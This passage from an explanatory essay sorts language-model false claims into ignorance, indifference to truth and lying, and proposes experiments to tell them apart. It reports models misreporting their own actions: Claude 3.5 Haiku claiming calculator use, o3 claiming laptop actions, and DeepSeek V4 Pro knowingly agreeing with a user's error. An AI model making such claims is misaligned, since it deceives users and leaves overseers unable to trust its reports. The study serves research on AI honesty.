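Some false claims fall between unknowing errors and lies. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to work with the cosine of 23,423, and it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. They found no sign of a real calculation in its activations and concluded that it was probably guessing. They called this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without regard for the truth. Their method doesn't capture everything the model computes, so they may have missed some calculation.

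o3's claims about its laptop may belong here too. They are the closest match to a patient who claims to have raised a paralysed arm, because both are false reports of an action. But the patient may have a planned movement to mistake for a real one. Nothing comparable is known for o3, which had enough information about its tools to reject the claim.

### What would settle a particular case

The examples so far call for different descriptions:

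| False claim | What the model could apparently tell | Description that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Hillier and Lieberman wrote a nonexistent book | It gave the same authors in every session | Unaware |
| 13 is a factor of 9,677 | It rejected the claim when asked separately | Failed to use its knowledge |
| Claude used a calculator | It had no calculator, and nothing suggested a calculation | Indifferent to the truth |
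| The letter's first sentence has 12 words | Its reasoning noted that the counts might be wrong | Claimed more certainty than it had |
| Traffic lights weigh cars | Its reasoning gave the correct explanation and called its agreement a lie | Lying |

The last entry, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro agrees with a mistaken user, is the strongest candidate for lying, though it is not a case of escalating fabrication. Even there, the hidden reasoning text may not reflect everything that produced the answer.

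For the nap study, a researcher could first ask the model in new sessions whether the paper exists. If the answer is consistently yes, "unaware" is a reasonable description. If the answer is usually no, the researcher could check the model's activations from the original conversation for a signal that separates real papers from invented ones. The researcher would also have to alter that signal and see whether the answer changes, because a classifier can detect signals that the model doesn't use.

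To test for lying, the researcher could change the risk of discovery without changing the evidence. The researcher would tell the model in one copy of the conversation that the user is about to look up every paper, and in the other that the user has no way to check. In both copies, the researcher would ask for the sample sizes of invented papers and of equally obscure real ones.

Suppose the model gives a sample size for 80% of both real and invented papers when the user can't check. If the rate drops to 50% for both when the model is warned that the user can check, the warning has only made it more cautious. If the rate drops to 20% for invented papers but only to 75% for real ones, the model can tell them apart and was more willing to invent when nobody would find out. That would be much better evidence of lying than a wrong answer that the model corrects in another session.
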